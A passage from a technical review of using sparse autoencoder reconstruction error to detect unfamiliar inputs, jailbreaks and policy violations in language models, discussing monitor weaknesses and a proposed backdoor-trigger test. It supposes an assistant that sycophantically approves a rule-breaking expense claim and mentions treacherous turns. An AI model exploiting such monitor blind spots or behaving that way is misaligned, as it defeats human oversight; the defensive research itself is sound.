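The gain on Russian with Qwen also improved the model's predictions. When the general dictionary's reconstructions replaced the activations, the model's prediction loss on Russian was 4.72, and the second dictionary lowered this to 2.06. On general text, the second dictionaries changed the explained variance and the prediction loss by less than 1%.

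At least some of the new atoms cover topics that the general dictionary lacked. One responds to the formation of supramolecular structures, and the three general atoms closest to it in direction respond to protein databases, scientific measurements and mineralogy. A general dictionary's error on chemistry therefore comes partly from missing atoms, which is the kind of error a detector is meant to find.

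The general dictionaries would still make poor domain detectors. With either model, they reconstruct UN debates about as well as general text. They reconstruct Russian clearly worse than general text with Qwen, but with Llama the explained variance is only 0.015 lower. Llama Scope's broader training text may explain this difference, although the two models also differ.

Reconstruction error is unusually large on chemistry text with both models, but apparently not because the text is hard for them. When the general dictionary's reconstructions replaced Qwen's activations, Qwen still predicted chemistry text much better than general text, with a loss of 0.94 compared with 2.39, even though the reconstructions were less accurate on chemistry. The chemistry text may be formulaic, but an operator would still be wrong to take the larger error as a sign that Qwen couldn't handle it.

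Comparing explained variance between kinds of text is also risky, because the usual formula divides the error by the variance of the activations on the text being tested. Suppose that variance is 10 on general text and 7 on chemistry. A mean squared error of 3 on both then gives an explained variance of 0.70 on general text and 0.57 on chemistry, a gap about as large as Qwen's in the table. One dominant direction can distort the figure much more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but fail to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction.

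### When forgetting is useful

The combined dictionary's reconstruction error can't be used to detect a domain, because the dictionary was designed to keep reconstructing general text as well as before. With Qwen, it explains 72% of the variance on both chemistry and general text.

For comparison, Koriagin and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole general dictionary on each domain. The result was much better on the domain and much worse on general text, which they call catastrophic forgetting. For a domain detector, that is the desired behavior. Dividing the unexplained variance after fine-tuning by the unexplained variance before it gives the change in squared error. The variance of the text cancels, so the problem with comparing different kinds of text does not arise:

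| Fine-tuned on | Error on that domain, relative to before | Error on general text, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.49 | 1.73 |
| Chemistry | 0.38 | 1.96 |
| Russian | 0.31 | 1.72 |

This is the best evidence in either refitting study that a dictionary can separate a domain from other text. The number of active atoms also supports this. Each fine-tuned dictionary used 50 atoms per token on its own domain. On general text, the dictionary fine-tuned on UN debates used 81, the chemistry one 95 and the Russian one 66. Even with the extra atoms, the error was larger on general text.

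The table also suggests that dividing the domain dictionary's error by a general dictionary's error on the same tokens would give a better score than the domain dictionary's error alone. Tokens that are hard for both dictionaries would no longer look foreign. The likelihood ratio in Shaheen and Mendelson's study works similarly, and the error ratio might well share its weakness on topics within one collection.

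These are averages over large bodies of text, so individual inputs may overlap even when the averages differ widely. Koriagin and colleagues also used web pages as the contrast, which is an easy one, and did not test a specialized dictionary on a neighboring domain, such as physics for the chemistry dictionary or parliamentary speeches for the UN one.

An operator could also use the number of active atoms from the second dictionary as a signal, instead of the reconstruction error. In their results, each second dictionary added five active atoms per token on its own domain, but at most about one on general text.

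The count of active atoms is not fully specific to a domain, because some of a second dictionary's atoms are also active on other text. When Koriagin and colleagues attached all three second dictionaries to Qwen at once, the number of active atoms on Russian text rose from 62 to 66, and the explained variance fell slightly. About four atoms per token trained on chemistry or UN debates were therefore active on Russian web pages. On chemistry text, the other two dictionaries added about two atoms per token. Allowing more active atoms makes them even less specific. A second dictionary for UN debates with 50 active atoms instead of five added 50 per token on the debates and 22 on general text.

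### A dictionary for medical exam questions

*Resurrecting the Salmon* describes dictionaries trained only on medical text. They reconstruct activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, use the same JumpReLU design as Gemma Scope, and range from about 16,000 to a million atoms. On medical text they explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's dictionaries at every level of sparsity, after training on 49 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

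The medical dictionaries left less total error than Gemma Scope. The linear part of that error, which Engels and colleagues associate with missing atoms, was smaller, but the nonlinear part, measured as a share of the activation's variance, was larger. This fits the idea that a general dictionary lacks atoms for medical concepts and that fitting a dictionary to the domain adds them.

The size of the error on medical text had become harder to predict from the activation. This helps a detector because the familiar tokens that exceed its threshold would be less likely to come from the same kinds of passage every time.

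However, the hospital also needs to know whether the error rises on text from outside medicine, and the paper reports no test on such text. If the medical dictionaries also reconstructed news articles better than Gemma Scope does, their error would be useless for telling medical text from other text. That seems unlikely, given the forgetting that Koriagin and colleagues observed, but it would be easy to check.

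The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The collection contains about 50 million tokens, nearly all of which were used for training, and the paper does not mention holding out any questions for the comparison. Dictionaries with up to a million atoms could have partly learned the particular questions.

The domain is also narrower than "medicine". About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put every example into the same layout so that the dictionary would not use atoms for differences in structure. That makes sense for interpretation, but a detector built on this dictionary could flag a discharge letter as unfamiliar because it has no answer options, and treat a chemistry exam in the same layout as fairly familiar.

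### How much do two domains share?

A domain dictionary has to contain much that isn't specific to its domain. The atoms that *Resurrecting the Salmon* presents as clinically relevant include ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, but also ones for negation, for words that introduce exceptions, and for the letters "lapse" in "prolapse". Legal text also has many negations and exceptions, so a medical dictionary could reconstruct those parts well.

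Atoms shared between domains dilute any score that averages error over a whole text. If one token in ten is specific to a foreign domain, and its error triples while the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 20%. A detector based on the tokens with the largest errors might work better, but it would be more sensitive to rare names and typos.

Researchers have not directly measured how many atoms two domains share in a language model's residual stream. Comparisons of separately fitted dictionaries suggest that the overlap is far from complete. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries for the embeddings of astronomy papers and machine-learning papers. A few pairs of atoms were nearly identical, but the vast majority of atoms had very different directions. The mismatch grew with the number of atoms and the number active at once. Peng and colleagues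 likewise found only partial overlap between dictionaries for different datasets.

These comparisons probably understate what the domains have in common, because two dictionaries for the same domain would not match perfectly either. They also compare atoms, while a detector relies on reconstruction error, and two dictionaries with different atoms can still reconstruct each other's text. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary still explained 45% of the variance on general text after fine-tuning on chemistry. But it started as a general dictionary, and one fitted to chemistry from scratch might explain less.

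High overlaps should be interpreted with the same caution. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.906 between the sets of atoms active on each of nine tasks. Only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 atoms were ever active, so almost any two tasks would have overlapped.

Sharing atoms does the most damage if it is concentrated among similar domains, as it was in a vision study by Shin and Kim. They took the 16 most active atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured the overlap between classes by Jaccard similarity, the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in either. On ViT-B/16, the similarity averaged 0.003 for two unrelated classes, most of which shared no atoms. It averaged 0.264 for a class and its nearest neighbor, which corresponds to about seven shared atoms out of 16. Different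 kinds of snake overlapped about 65 times as much as random classes did.

If text behaves in the same way, a dictionary for cardiology would lack many atoms needed for maritime law but contain many needed for veterinary medicine. Reconstruction error would then be useful mainly for inputs that simpler methods can already detect.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

A dictionary can represent a domain only if its contents come from the domain rather than from chance in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

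Two dictionaries of about 33,000 atoms for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their atoms. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 atoms each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms appeared in none of the other eight. Dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their atoms when they were larger or had more active atoms, and a larger fraction when they were trained longer. Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty also shared a larger fraction than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

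Many of the unshared atoms have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose list one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Two other unshared atoms in their short list also concern legal text. These are selected examples, but they show that whether a dictionary has a dedicated atom for a legal citation can depend on the random seed.

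The number of atoms matters too, because a larger dictionary both adds new atoms and refines old ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) also found this, according to Koriagin and colleagues. A medical dictionary of 16,000 atoms may therefore divide medicine quite differently from one of a million.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) defend dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, arguing that the unstable atoms jointly describe a reproducible space even though the atoms themselves are not reproducible. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each atom in one dictionary, they measured the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. Their rule compares only the decoder directions and lets several atoms match the same atom, but they report that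 one-to-one matching gives nearly the same results.

Most atoms appeared either in almost every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). The stable atoms accounted for most of the reconstruction. Removing them raised the error far more than removing four times as many unstable atoms, a ratio meant to offset how rarely unstable atoms are active. The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Together they occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable atoms (about 60% of the space, compared with 80%), and their main directions in one run also fitted the unstable atoms from other runs well.

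This is good evidence that the variation between runs is not just noise, but a stable space doesn't guarantee a stable error. Suppose one run learns the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs span the plane, but if a code may use only one atom, the activation $(3,0)$ has no error in the first run and a squared error of 4.5 in the second. The error depends on the smaller subspaces spanned by a few atoms at a time, and those change when the atoms rotate. A space that fills 60% of the available dimensions also excludes too little to define a domain.

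The average error seems stable. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns satellite data, changing the seed moved the explained variance by less than 0.01. Suresh and colleagues' energy score was similarly stable. So an operator who refits a domain dictionary can probably expect a similar average error on familiar text.

Unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so an unusual but legitimate request may depend more on atoms that another run would not have found. Averaging the reconstruction error over several dictionaries would make it less dependent on any one run. Comparing the errors of individual tokens across runs, on both familiar and unfamiliar text, would show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

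A smaller dictionary might also help. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs of a 15-atom dictionary for sentences from a reasoning model matched on 93.3% of their atoms. Fifteen atoms are far too few to reconstruct clinical text closely, but a narrow domain may need fewer than the tens of thousands in published general dictionaries.

As a different remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This selection could hurt domain detection if the atoms specific to a domain tend to reappear less often across runs.

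### Sixteen fixed atoms per class

Even within one dictionary, the set of active atoms describes a class poorly. Shin and Kim found that on ViT-B/16, the sets for two images from the same class have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.09. With 32 active atoms per image, the two images share about five. This is far more than expected by chance in a dictionary of 6,144 atoms, but a rule that requires a particular set would reject nearly every member of the class.

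The average over a class is steadier, and Shin and Kim use it to build a detector. They fit one TopK dictionary to the final activations of an image classifier, after rescaling each activation to length 1. For each class $c$ they then take these steps:

- They average the codes of the class's training images and keep the 16 atoms with the highest averages.
- They replace the 16 directions, which may overlap, with 16 perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. These form the columns of a matrix $Q_c$.
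- They project up to 300 training images of the class onto this subspace and record the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the results.

For a new image with activation $x$, the detector takes the class $\hat c$ that the classifier predicts and computes

$$z(x) = \left\| \Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1/2}\big(Q_{\hat c}^\top (x-b) - \mu_{\hat c}\big) \right\|^2,$$

where $b$ is the dictionary's constant vector. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance inside the 16-dimensional subspace.

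Suppose a class has two typical directions. Their strengths are uncorrelated, with means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with strengths 9 and 3 lies two standard deviations from the mean and scores 4. An image with strengths 5 and 5 is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it lies four standard deviations away and scores 16. Two atoms in these directions would reconstruct both images with zero error.

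The method thus measures whether an image has abnormal amounts of its predicted class's typical features. It leaves out whatever lies outside the class's subspace, which is the part that reconstruction error measures. This suits near-OOD images, which have the typical features of their predicted class but perhaps in the wrong proportions. It works less well on photographs of plain textures, which deviate little within the subspace.

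Shin and Kim use $z$ only to supplement other detectors. They put both scores on a common scale and add half of $z$ to the other score. This raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 pairings of 18 detectors with seven image networks. The consistency is impressive because they used the same weight everywhere and did not tune it on unfamiliar images.

The gains are modest for the best detectors. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on rescaled vectors rises from 0.799 to 0.811, but on far-OOD images it falls from 0.933 to 0.923. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the combined detector still accepts 64% of near-OOD images.

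To find out what produces the gain, Shin and Kim kept the rest of the method and changed the subspace. These are the average near-OOD AUROCs over the seven networks, always in combination with the same Mahalanobis detector:

| Subspace for each class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (the Mahalanobis detector alone) | 0.778 |
| The 16 most active atoms | 0.797 |
| 16 principal components of the class | 0.797 |
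| 16 principal components of all images | 0.792 |
| The 16 coordinates with the largest averages | 0.785 |
| 16 random atoms | 0.777 |
| 16 random directions | 0.777 |

Random atoms and random directions add nothing, so the choice of atoms matters. But principal components of the class do as well as the chosen atoms on average, and better on five of the seven networks. The chosen atoms never fall more than 0.009 below the best subspace on any network, while the principal components fall as much as 0.019 below it. A dictionary is therefore a reliable way to find the subspace, though it isn't necessary.

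The covariance of each class also matters. When Shin and Kim gave all classes a common covariance, the AUROC on ResNet-50 fell from 0.782 for the full method to 0.748, barely above the 0.747 of the Mahalanobis detector alone.

The method may also be less sensitive to differences between training runs. Rotating the 16 directions within their subspace leaves $z$ unchanged, so it wouldn't matter if another run split the same subspace into different atoms. However, the reproducible spaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found have hundreds of dimensions, and subspaces of 16 dimensions may not be as reproducible.

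The need for class labels is the main obstacle to using this method for text. Shin and Kim need the class of each training image to choose the atoms and to estimate the mean and covariance, and they need the classifier's prediction to decide which subspace applies to a new image. A language model predicts tokens, not the category of a request. The hospital may have thousands of legitimate requests that aren't sorted into types, and if they were all treated as one class, the same 16 directions would have to describe everything from prescriptions to appointments.

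The classifier's training also helps by pushing images of the same class together in the final layer, where the method takes its measurements. A language model's training does not do the same for requests of the same type, because its activations have to support predicting the next token, and two such requests can differ a great deal at any given token.

One could cluster the hospital's requests by their average activations and build a subspace for each cluster. A new request would go to the nearest cluster, which would replace the predicted class. CLINC150, on which the transition detector failed, has labels for its 150 intents, so one could use it to compare clusters with true labels. The test should include principal components, since they matched the atoms on images, and it could start with them before anyone fits a dictionary.

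## Can a dictionary stand for a policy?

A hospital that could recognize clinical text would still need rules for what its assistant may do with it. Such a policy sets out what is allowed, while the reconstruction error depends on what was common in the text used to train the model and the dictionary. Four requests to the hospital's assistant show how the two can disagree:

| | Common kind of text | Rare kind of text |
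|---|---|---|
| Allowed | When does the pharmacy close? | The same question in Faroese |
| Forbidden | What did my neighbor's blood test show? | The same question in a homemade cipher |

At best, a detector based on reconstruction error flags the inputs in the right-hand column. It then blocks the Faroese visitor and allows the question about the neighbor, which is in plain English and on an everyday medical subject. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues has the same weakness, since it rises for Shakespeare and modern poetry, which few policies forbid.

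Sometimes the wording contains no sign of a violation. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a landscaping firm's agent quotes $10,005, the customer asks for $8,504, and the agent politely declines. This counts as a violation because the policy required the agent to grant any requested discount of up to 15%. Under a policy with a 10% limit, the same words would comply. If the model isn't given the policy, its activations are identical in both cases, so no score computed from them can classify both correctly. The label is also open to dispute, because a 15% discount brings the price to $8,504.25, which is 25 cents more than the customer asked to pay.

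### Jailbreaks that succeed and jailbreaks that fail

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Suresh and colleagues suspect that successful jailbreaks exploit unfamiliar regions of the activation space. They think the base model knows the subject matter, but later safety training may have covered it thinly. "Unfamiliar" would then mean unlike the examples used in safety training. Goodfire fitted their dictionary to chatbot conversations, so it does not represent those examples.

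They ran 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, through Llama 3.1 8B. A Google model graded the answers, and 4,571 of the prompts (46%) counted as successful. They then encoded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each prompt.

Of the 100 atoms most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed prompts activated 5.3. Selecting the atoms this way made a gap in that direction practically certain. Selecting the 100 atoms most correlated with failure would have made failed prompts appear to activate more.

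Chance could account for part of the gap. If none of the dictionary's 65,536 atoms were related to success, and each were independently active on 7.5% of prompts, the 100 atoms with the highest correlations in a sample of this size would still show a gap of about 1.7. The observed gap is 4.9, so some of the atoms probably distinguish the two groups. That doesn't make the successful prompts unfamiliar, because an atom can be typical of one group and still be common in ordinary text.

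The total number of active atoms is better evidence because it involves no selection, and it was also higher for successful prompts. But elaborate prompts might activate more atoms and, for unrelated reasons, succeed more often. Suresh and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error for either group.

They also tried a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of one kind and treats everything outside it as abnormal. Using only the count of additional active atoms, it classified 67.8% of prompts correctly, with nearly the same accuracy on both groups. Calling every prompt a failure would have been right about 54% of the time. If the count covers only the 100 selected atoms, the detector also relied indirectly on labels, since choosing those atoms required examples of both outcomes.

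An operator enforcing a policy has to compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. Suresh and colleagues say they did not aim to do this, and these prompts are all attempts to get past the model's safety training.

### Moving the codes toward refusal

They also retrained the model by adding a small number of weights to the attention layers before layer 19 and training them to move the codes of successful jailbreaks toward the average code of failed ones. The retrained model complied with 7% of 1,988 held-out prompts, down from 46%. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions dropped by 0.09%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, it refused 3.0%, compared with 3.5% before.

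This is a good result for a defense, but it does not validate reconstruction error as a detector, because the procedure needs only the encoder and does not use the reconstruction error. Training used each prompt's outcome as a label and the model's average state when it refuses as the target. Moving activations toward that state should produce more refusals whether or not the successful prompts were unfamiliar.

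The dictionary may not be necessary either. One could test this by moving the raw activations toward the average activation of refused prompts and seeing whether compliance falls as far, but Suresh and colleagues do not report this control. They compare their method with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that flagged only 48.3% of the adversarial prompts. That figure is not directly comparable with the 7%, because it measures detection by a general-purpose classifier, and the 7% measures compliance after training on prompts from the same collection.

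The retraining may also have made the model comply with a small number of prompts it had originally refused, which the averages don't show. Of the prompts that had originally succeeded, 90.4% now failed, so about 4.4% of all prompts succeeded both before and after retraining. If Suresh and colleagues graded both figures in the same way, the rest of the 7%, roughly 50 prompts, must be ones that the original model had refused.

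### Compliant answers as the reference set

Rachmil and colleagues make the strongest case for treating a violation as something unfamiliar, and they use no dictionary. Their method checks an assistant's answers against a written policy:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 100 prompts for each category of policy, each with one compliant and one violating answer.
- An open model processes these exchanges. The last-token activations for the compliant answers to 80 of the prompts supply a mean and a spread.
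- The other 20 prompts, with both kinds of answer, determine which layer to use and where to set the threshold.
- For a new exchange, the detector finds the category with the most similar mean and uses that category's settings to compute a score.

The score comes from whitening, which rescales the activations so that compliant ones have equal spread in every direction that the method keeps:

$$s(x) = \left\|\Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x-\mu)\right\|.$$

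Here $\mu$ is the mean of the compliant activations, the columns of $U$ are the 15 directions along which they vary most, and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along those directions. The score is a Mahalanobis distance inside a 15-dimensional subspace, much like the distance Shin and Kim compute for each class of image. Like theirs, it does not measure anything outside the subspace, so its success is not evidence that reconstruction error would work.

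They tested the method on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations that each come with a policy and a label. The results are F1 scores, given as percentages. Missed violations and false alarms both lower F1, which is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of violations caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms.

| Detector | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| Whitening, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |
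| Whitening, Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening, Gemma 2 9B | 75.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B, a model fine-tuned for this task | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the policy and asked to judge | 70.1 |
| Whitening, Mistral 7B | 66.8 |
| Linear classifier on Qwen3-8B activations | 63.8 |

Four of the five whitening detectors beat a model fine-tuned on far more labeled data. The best detector's lead is uncertain because the paper reports its score as 86.0 in one table and 82.2 in another. In the second table, a nearest-neighbor score reaches 78.5 and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance only 67.2. The ordinary distance requires estimating the data's spread in thousands of directions, and 80 examples are too few for that.

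Other models wrote the conversations in DynaBench, so the activations come from a model that processes each conversation after it is finished. Rachmil and colleagues describe these activations as conditioned on the policy's rules, which suggests that the model's input includes the rules along with the conversation. Its last activation could then reflect its assessment of whether the answer follows them. This would explain how the method can handle cases like the landscaper's discount, where the words alone don't show whether a rule was broken. It would also mean that the detector responds to a broken rule that the model has identified, rather than to unusual text.

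The reference set has to be narrow. The AUROC was 0.84 when each category had its own mean and spread, but 0.67 when all twelve shared one. A detector with a high F1 can also raise many false alarms. In the category for HIPAA, the United States law on medical privacy, F1 was 0.89, but the detector flagged 41% of the compliant conversations, so a hospital could hardly use it at that threshold.

Thresholds also transferred poorly to a different kind of record. Rachmil and colleagues collected 25 violating and 25 compliant records of an airline agent from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The AUROC was good, at 0.87, but F1 was 0.67 with the threshold from the generated examples. A detector that flagged all 50 records would get the same F1. Resetting the threshold with 14 labeled records raised F1 to 0.86. The largest calibration set had 50 records, as many as the whole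 test, so calibration and test records apparently overlapped.

When an attacker added conflicting instructions to the text, the method's F1 fell by about 4%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 21% for DynaGuard-8B.

Rachmil and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how clearly a model's activations encode the policy, and that it may degrade when the calibration examples do not resemble real use. They did not systematically test it at low false-alarm rates. The method, which they call "training-free", still needs labeled violations to choose the layer and threshold.

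### An autoencoder for safety scores

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports very good jailbreak detection from reconstruction error in models that accept both images and text, but its autoencoder receives classifier probabilities rather than activations. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates from the activation how likely the input is to be harmful. The classifiers learn from 100 pairs of harmless and openly harmful inputs, none of them jailbreaks. Each input then becomes a list of probabilities, one for each layer whose classifier is at least 90% accurate. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct these lists for 320 harmless inputs, and its squared error on a new list is the score.

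Suppose there are three layers, and harmless inputs usually get a probability of about 0.1 at each. A jailbreak disguises its purpose but still gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the autoencoder has learned only the harmless pattern and returns 0.1 for every layer, the total squared error is 0.29. For a harmless input with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is 0.01.

The average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.971 and 0.984 on the three models tested, and the lowest value for any single attack was 0.880. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, reported averages of 0.9999 over five attacks. It reported 1.000 for the same model and attack that scored 0.880 in the newer paper. The method is probably still good, but its accuracy seems to depend a lot on the details of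 the test.

When Liang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the raw activations from all layers, performance dropped more than with any other change they tried. Error on the probabilities works as a warning because the classifiers, trained on labeled harmful examples, have already removed most of what is unrelated to safety. A large error there means that the input seems unusually harmful, while a large error on an activation could equally come from a rare language or an odd layout.

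The comparison puts raw activations at some disadvantage, because they contain far more values than 320 examples can constrain and the autoencoder was not sparse. A published dictionary, fitted to billions of tokens, would reconstruct ordinary activations much better, but it would still contain no information about which kinds of unfamiliarity matter for the policy.

Liang and colleagues set their threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on about 100 harmless inputs, so they accept false alarms on roughly one in ten such inputs. They note that they did not test attacks designed to manipulate the model's internal representations.

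### When a refusal raises the error

The text used to fit a dictionary also affects how well the dictionary represents refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) examines the refusal direction in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had linked this direction in activation space to refusing requests. Dictionaries fitted to web text from the Pile could not rebuild it from a few interpretable atoms. Their most relevant atom was too general and steered the model's refusals less effectively than the direction itself. Dictionaries fitted to chat data rebuilt the direction better and had better atoms for steering.

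This study concerns a single direction, not the error on whole prompts, but it suggests that an alarm based on reconstruction error could work backwards, with higher error when the model obeys its policy than when it breaks it. Suppose the refusal direction is perpendicular to every atom in the dictionary. When the model is about to refuse, its activation has a component of 3 along this direction, which adds 9 to the squared error. A jailbreak that suppresses this component also removes the 9.

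A dictionary fitted to chat should avoid this problem, but its error would then depend little on whether the model refuses. One could instead fit a dictionary only to refusals. A tentative reply to this idea in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* is that such a dictionary might split the few concepts it needs into many niche combinations.

### Sparse codes against linear probes

An operator who has labeled examples of harmful requests can use them to detect such requests instead of relying on unfamiliarity, most simply with a linear probe on the activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse probes, which use the strengths of a few atoms, at detecting harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks of kinds that were not in the training data. They had expected sparse probes to transfer better because they would be less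 likely to pick up accidental patterns, but the linear probes were nearly perfect and the sparse ones did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse probes in conditions where they might have an advantage, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift, but they did not consistently beat simpler methods. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is for other tasks.

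On DynaBench, Rachmil and colleagues found that linear classifiers did worse than whitening with the same examples, so labels don't always make a linear probe the better choice. The classifiers learned from short generated exchanges and had to judge longer conversations under many different rules. Harmful intent may be a simpler property to learn.

None of these comparisons tests reconstruction error, because a probe learns from labels and an error-based alarm does not. They raise the possibility that some information about harmful intent ends up in the error, which a sparse probe cannot access. The information could also be in the code but spread over too many atoms for a sparse probe to use. Even if the information is in the error, the error's squared length may not reveal it, because squared length weights all directions equally. Fitting a linear probe to the error vector could test whether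 the information is there.

None of these studies reports a deployed system that enforces a policy with a dictionary's reconstruction error. Rachmil and colleagues measured how long their detector takes to run on benchmark conversations. It adds 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation if the operator already has the activations, and just under a second if a separate model has to process the text.

### Does misbehavior have to look unfamiliar inside the model?

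Alignment researchers debated this question after the experiment in which GPT-2's dictionaries failed on texts longer than 128 tokens. One participant took the failure as further evidence that dictionaries work poorly even slightly outside their training distribution. That would be a problem for detecting a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise, or misgeneralization, in which a model applies the wrong lesson from its training to a new situation. The same participant still thought dictionaries might help with other forms of anomaly detection.

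Another participant made the objection described earlier, that a model can misbehave while its activations look ordinary. This person thought it was too early to know how well dictionaries would work for abstract reasoning. Ideally, a dictionary would generalize as far as the model does.

The first worry matters less for an alarm based on reconstruction error, which works only if the dictionary fails on unfamiliar activations. The objection is harder to answer. Suppose an assistant has learned that friendly agreement earns approval, and it approves an expense claim that breaks the rules. Its activations may look just like those from thousands of legitimate approvals. An ideal dictionary would make the alarm even less useful. If the dictionary generalized as far as the model, its error would be small wherever the model functions competently, even when the model was doing something forbidden.

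The success of whitening doesn't settle whether a dictionary can stand for a policy, because the activations in the DynaBench test came from a model reading someone else's conversation. A model that itself breaks a rule, either deliberately or without recognizing the violation, may have quite different activations.

Researchers could test this by training a model to break a rule whenever a certain rare phrase appears. They would also train it on a second, equally rare phrase that has no effect on its behavior, then fit a dictionary to the model's activations on text that contains neither phrase. If reconstruction error rose equally for both phrases, it would reflect the rare wording. If it rose more for the phrase that triggers the violation, across many pairs of phrases, that would be evidence that the error also depends on the misbehavior.
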